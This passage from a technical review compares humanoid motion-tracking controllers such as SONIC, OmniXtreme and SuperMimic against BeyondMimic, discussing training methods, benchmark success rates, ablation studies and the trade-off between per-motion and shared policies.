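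Luo and colleagues tested the policy on 7,016 clips showing kinds of movement absent from training. An attempt failed if the height of the robot's root, hands or feet was off by more than 0.25 m. The largest network, with 42 million parameters, succeeded on 99.6% of the clips, and the smallest, with 1.2 million, on 98.0%. Even the smallest network therefore generalized well, though it failed five times as often as the largest. More training data and more GPUs also raised the success rate.

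On a real G1, the policy completed 123 of 124 motions, with one attempt at each. This is better evidence of reliability than BeyondMimic's 29 completed clips, because the August paper doesn't report how many attempts those took. The average position error rose only from 22 mm in simulation to 26 mm on the robot, but the error at the feet rose from 29 to 54 mm. However, the 124 motions don't test BeyondMimic's hardest stunts, and Luo and colleagues warn that the robot may lose balance in very dynamic movements.

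SONIC also uses the design that the BeyondMimic team had argued against, in which a planner generates reference poses and a tracker follows them. The planner plans the next 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of motion and can replan every 0.1 seconds. Luo and colleagues randomly disturbed the tracker's references during training to prepare it for unrealistic plans. Each new plan also continues from the previous one, which should reduce sudden changes of plan. In simulated tests at commanded speeds of up to 5 m/s, the robot stayed upright in 197 of 200 runs, compared with 86 of 200 for OpenHomie, a controller built for walking. These results weaken the case against planners, but SONIC's paper doesn't compare its planner with BeyondMimic's diffusion model.

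An operator can also control the robot live, through a virtual-reality headset or an ordinary camera. Luo and colleagues used recordings of these sessions to train a model that turns camera images and instructions into codes for the policy, so the robot could work without an operator. It picked up an apple and put it on a plate in 18 of 20 trials. In 6 of 10 trials, it carried a soda can to a bin, opened the lid with a foot pedal and threw the can in.

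*SONIC-K1* (2026) has since moved the tracker to the Booster K1, a smaller humanoid, using a single GPU.

### OmniXtreme: why flips suffer in a shared policy

An average over thousands of everyday movements can hide poor results on a few dozen acrobatic ones. For *OmniXtreme*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected about 60 acrobatic motions, including flips, handsprings and breakdancing, and called the set XtremeMotion. The work first appeared in February 2026, and the team presented it at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in July.

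Wang and colleagues blame two things for the loss of accuracy in simulation. The usual simple networks have trouble representing very different movements, and motions interfere with each other when one network learns them all by reinforcement learning. Suppose $g_1$ is the change in the network's parameters that would most improve a flip, and $g_2$ the one that would most improve a walk. A small step of size $\eta$ along their sum changes the reward for the flip by about

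$$\Delta J_1 \approx \eta\, g_1 \cdot (g_1 + g_2) = \eta\,\big(\|g_1\|^2 + g_1 \cdot g_2\big)$$

If $g_1$ has length 1 and $g_2$ has length 3, with an angle of 120 degrees between them, the bracket is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, so the step that improves the walk makes the flip worse. A policy trained on many motions may settle on cautious movements that suit most of them.

To test the effect of variety, the team trained policies on larger and larger sets of motions and evaluated them on the same ten. With ordinary reinforcement learning, accuracy on those ten fell steadily as the library grew, and then success dropped sharply. This fits the explanation, but spreading a fixed amount of training over more motions could cause a similar decline.

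To address this problem, OmniXtreme starts with a separate specialist policy for each motion, much like BeyondMimic's trackers. The robot then practises under the control of a shared network. In every state the robot reaches, the specialist for that motion supplies the command it would give, and the shared network learns to reproduce it. Because these states include ones caused by the shared network's own mistakes, the network also learns how to recover from them.

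The shared network uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes a specialist's command $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ and asks the network $v_\theta$ for the direction from one to the other:

$$a_t = (1-t)\,a + t\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \big\| v_\theta(a_t, t, o) - (\epsilon - a) \big\|^2$$

Here $o$ contains the robot's measurements and the reference, and $t$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise). Like BeyondMimic's diffusion model, OmniXtreme starts from noise and removes it in several steps, but its network follows a reference motion.

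A remaining problem is that the motors can't deliver what the simulator allows. A real motor loses torque as it speeds up, and a hard landing can overload its electronics. If a knee resists with 100 N·m while it bends at 10 rad/s, it absorbs

$$P = \tau\,\omega = -100 \times 10 = -1{,}000 \text{ watts}$$

and the motor works as a generator. This can trigger the robot's overcurrent protection in the middle of a landing. Wang and colleagues therefore train a small second policy that adds corrections to the shared network's commands. Its simulator lowers the available torque at high speed and includes friction in the motors, and its reward penalizes strong braking at the knees.

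This stage also varies the simulation more, with starting disturbances up to 50% larger, small steps in the floor, and looser rules for ending an attempt. Flips became stable on the robot once the simulator included the motors' limits. Breakdancing also needed the wider variation, and the other acrobatics needed the penalty on braking as well. So BeyondMimic's advice to avoid excessive randomization may apply mainly to the stage when a policy first learns the motion.

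The complete system succeeded in 143 of 157 attempts (91%) at 24 extreme motions on a real G1. Flips worked in 53 of 55 attempts and breakdancing in 19 of 22. It ran entirely on the robot's own computer, with a delay of about 10 milliseconds.

### SuperMimic: practice inside a learned simulator

The approaches so far all learn by trying random variations and reinforcing those that turn out well. In SuperMimic, published in October 2026, Liao and colleagues instead calculate how each command should change. A neural network first learns to predict the robot's next state from its current state, the action and physical properties such as friction. It learns this from practice in an ordinary simulator. The policy then trains inside the learned model, for 32 steps (0.64 seconds) at a time, to increase

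$$\hat J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{31} \gamma^t\, \hat c_t\, \hat r_{t+1} + \gamma^{32}\, \hat c_{32}\, V(\hat s_{32})\right]$$

The hats mark predictions. $\hat c_t$ is the predicted chance that the attempt is still running, and the critic $V$ estimates the reward after the last step. Training alternates between collecting practice, improving the model and improving the policy.

Because the model is a neural network, software can differentiate through it. Leaving out the policy's later reactions, the effect of an action on a reward three steps later is a product of simple derivatives:

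$$\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial a_0} = \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial \hat s_3}\;\frac{\partial \hat s_3}{\partial \hat s_2}\;\frac{\partial \hat s_2}{\partial \hat s_1}\;\frac{\partial \hat s_1}{\partial a_0}$$

Suppose the pelvis is 2 cm too low, and the model predicts that a slightly straighter knee setpoint would raise it three steps later. The derivative directly gives the direction in which to adjust that setpoint and those of the other 28 joints. PPO would have to estimate these directions from many attempts in which all 29 commands vary at random.

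PPO needed about 64 times as many steps to reach the same result when training inside the same learned model. The model runs more than ten times as fast as the simulator at practical batch sizes. Its prediction error hardly changed as the motion library grew from 1 to 264 hours, since every added motion involves the same robot and floor.

Liao and colleagues compared SuperMimic with SONIC's released policy on 129,514 motions. They measured failures and normalized return, which is the reward collected over a motion as a share of the maximum. SuperMimic passed SONIC's return within 3 hours of training on one H100, a GPU with up to 5.5 times the peak throughput of SONIC's L40s. At that point SuperMimic failed on 25 motions, while SONIC failed on 179. After 9.8 hours on two GPUs, SuperMimic failed on none.

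SONIC's failures included all 44 flips and all 22 side rolls, so it is very reliable on ordinary movement but poor at some of the stunts BeyondMimic became known for. After the first 3 hours, SuperMimic failed on one flip and two side rolls.

The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which the paper states. Both systems trained on the 129,514 motions, so the failure counts measure how completely each policy learned those motions and don't test new ones. The test also uses SuperMimic's own failure rule, which SuperMimic trained under. That rule checks the height and tilt of the pelvis, whereas SONIC's checks the height of the pelvis, hands and feet but no tilt. Under SuperMimic's rule, an arm hanging down would not count as a failure. Still, the tilt limit is reasonable for a flip, because a robot that merely hops should fail.

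The GPU-hours differ by a factor of more than 1,000, which is too much to attribute to the faster GPU alone. But SONIC's run also trained encoders for human poses and head-and-hand tracking, which the 3-hour figure doesn't cover. The evidence from the real robot is so far limited to a skipping jump, a side roll and two flips, without a count of attempts.

*Trust What Repeats* (2026), a November follow-up, partly resolves the uncertainty left by the overlap between training and test motions. It runs SuperMimic with its published settings but excludes every performance of a test motion from training, including those by other actors and mirror images. SuperMimic still reached an average return of about 0.953, and the paper's improved method reached 0.967. SuperMimic evidently doesn't depend on training on the exact motion, though the average could hide failures on a few hard motions.

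SuperMimic also casts some doubt on OmniXtreme's diagnosis. Its policy is a plain network that learned all the motions together, with no specialists, and it could do nearly all the flips. So joint training and simple networks don't have to ruin acrobatics, though XtremeMotion may be harder than the flips in SuperMimic's library. PPO's noisy estimates may be a large part of the trouble. Similarly, *QTOP* (2026) treats learning many motions at once as the main bottleneck, but it keeps PPO and changes its critic and optimizer.

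### BeyondMimic as a baseline

Three of the later papers retrain BeyondMimic and report its success rate. For SONIC, Luo and colleagues use the public code to train one BeyondMimic policy on many LAFAN1 motions. OmniXtreme trains one BeyondMimic policy on LAFAN1 and XtremeMotion together. *OmniTrack* (2026), a tracker that first converts reference motions into physically possible ones, uses LAFAN1 and about eight hours of other motion capture. It gives its baselines, including BeyondMimic, the same motions unconverted.

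| Comparison | Test motions | BeyondMimic | The paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | New kinds of movement | 82.0% | 98.5% |
| | New performances of known movements | 85.4% | 99.2% |
| | PHUMA collection | 73.8% | 97.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | LAFAN1 and XtremeMotion | 83.0% | 98.5% |
| | XtremeMotion only | 79.5% | 95.6% |
| | New motions from AMASS | 85.3% | 89.5% |
| *OmniTrack* | Highly dynamic motions | 70.0% | 84.8% |

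These numbers are weak evidence of how well BeyondMimic works as its team used it in August, with a separate policy for each recording. Luo and colleagues class it as a tracker for single motions. Of Fu and colleagues' five clips, there was only one that it often failed to finish when trained that way. A policy that sees only the current frame of the reference is also at a disadvantage when it must follow many motions.

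The comparison with SONIC is the most uneven, because SONIC learned from 611 hours of motion and BeyondMimic from at most about 2.5 hours. Luo and colleagues say the results mainly reflect scale and differences between the datasets. With so little data, BeyondMimic's 82% success rate on new kinds of movement is respectable. Where the robot succeeded, the average position error was 41 mm for BeyondMimic and 24 mm for SONIC. The true gap is probably larger, since the average leaves out the motions on which BeyondMimic failed.

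OmniXtreme's comparison is more informative because all methods used the same training motions and networks of similar capacity. It also includes a version that distils specialists into a simple network. On the full library, success rose from 83.0% with joint reinforcement learning to 94.9% with this simple distillation, 97.2% with flow matching, and 98.5% with the corrections for the motors. Most of the gain came from training specialists first, which BeyondMimic also does. Flow matching helped more on XtremeMotion alone than on the full library, raising success from 89.2% to 95.2%.

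SuperMimic's paper reports a related test of BeyondMimic's PPO settings, using SuperMimic's reward and inputs, which include ten future frames. On the 40 LAFAN1 recordings, a single policy reached a return of 0.60 after 18 hours on one GPU and 0.72 on eight. SuperMimic reached 0.82 in 1.2 hours on one GPU. Adding future frames alone evidently doesn't make BeyondMimic's training efficient for one policy that tracks many motions.

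Success rates in different rows of the table aren't directly comparable, because a score depends on the references, the simulator, the starting state and the rule for failure as well as on the policy (*HumanTracker*, 2026). In MimicAll's benchmark, for example, an attempt fails only if an error of at least 0.8 m or 1.6 rad lasts a tenth of a second, so a robot could pass with errors that would end an attempt at once under SONIC's rule.

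### Changing one design choice at a time

Comparisons between complete systems can't show which part of a system made the difference. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, therefore changed one choice at a time in a single G1 tracker. They trained every version on 11,151 motions, which took about 25 hours on one consumer GPU, and tested it on 1,024 others. All versions finished all the tests without falling, so the differences are in accuracy and effort. Several of the choices also appear in BeyondMimic:

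| Choice | In BeyondMimic | Effect in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reference joint speeds as an input | Yes | Without them, errors are 7–15% higher |
| Past measurements as an input | Only the last action | Without ten past steps, base errors are 38–50% higher and body errors 10–11% higher |
| Output added to a fixed angle | Yes | Body position and orientation errors are 5–6% higher than with the reference angle |
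| Gains based on motor inertia | Yes | Similar accuracy to stiffer gains, with lower peak torques |

The test of the gains is the most direct test of BeyondMimic's design, because the study's standard version uses BeyondMimic's formulas for both stiffness and action scale. The alternative uses hand-picked values from other trackers, mostly with higher stiffness. It tracked arm and leg motion slightly better and base motion slightly worse, but raised average peak torque by 13% overall and 41% in the upper body.

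On the real robot, both versions completed a crouch. With the stiffer gains, the ankles oscillated visibly afterwards and the peak torque was 75 N·m instead of 55, although the average torque hardly changed. This supports BeyondMimic's rule, but the two versions also differed in action scale and damping. An action of 1 at the knee commands 75 N·m with the stiffer settings and 35 with BeyondMimic's, and the stiffer settings give most leg joints less damping for their stiffness. Any of these differences could have contributed to the torque peaks.

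Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's policy did better with past measurements, but it may need them to infer the robot's linear velocity, which it never receives. BeyondMimic uses almost no past measurements but usually supplies a velocity estimate, so the result may not apply to it. In *ZEST*'s 15-motion policy, by contrast, adding 20 past or future steps slowed learning or prevented it. The *ZEST* team used simple networks and fixed training times, and cautions that other designs might give different results. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman first compress the history with a separate network, which may explain part of the disagreement. They also found no clear benefit from extending the history from 10 to 20 steps.

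Their study covers one robot and one standard version, so it can't show how the choices interact. For instance, using a fixed nominal angle made performance only slightly worse with these soft joints but much worse in *ZEST*.

### A policy for each motion or one for all

Separate policies still have an advantage in accuracy when training time is limited, because all the practice goes into one motion. The ZEST team gives this as its reason for using them on its robots. Its paper contains the average joint-angle errors of separate Atlas policies on the real robot and of a shared one in simulation:

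| Motion | Separate policy, real robot | Shared policy, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.057 rad | 0.055 rad |
| Jog | 0.041 rad | 0.076 rad |
| Cartwheel | 0.084 rad | 0.088 rad |
| Roll on all fours | 0.064 rad | 0.086 rad |
| Dance | 0.054 rad | 0.096 rad |
| Handstand with a turn of the back | 0.074 rad | 0.147 rad |

The separate policies were more accurate on five of the six motions, even though the shared policy was tested in simulation, which is normally easier. The comparison was not controlled, and longer training might have helped the shared policy.

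Separate policies also take little compute to start with. At ten GPU-hours per skill, SONIC's 21,000 GPU-hours would train about 2,100 policies, ignoring differences between the GPUs. Training ten policies makes sense for a stage show with ten stunts, and improving one can't make the other nine worse. Training a separate policy for each of 317,189 clips would take more than three million GPU-hours. SuperMimic weakens this advantage of separate policies even for small collections, because it needs only 3 GPU-hours for 129,514 motions, fewer than *ZEST* needs for one skill, though on a much faster GPU.

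Separate policies can't follow a motion that didn't exist when training began, such as a new dance or a live operator's movements. SONIC's policy can follow both without retraining. Its encoder for human poses takes ten frames covering about 0.2 seconds, so a robot copying a live performer presumably lags by at least that much.

A shared policy can also go from one movement to the next without switching networks, and a planner or another model can control it through the same input. BeyondMimic's diffusion model provides some of this flexibility, but it relies on the skills of its trackers. With SONIC, by contrast, an operator can show the robot a movement that was not in its training data.

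OmniXtreme combines the two approaches by using separate policies as teachers. This keeps much of their accuracy on flips and handsprings, but its advantage over the BeyondMimic baseline shrinks to about four points on new motions from AMASS, where it succeeded in 89.5% of cases. The teachers can't demonstrate motions they weren't trained on, so for live control the breadth of the training data may matter more than the quality of the teachers.
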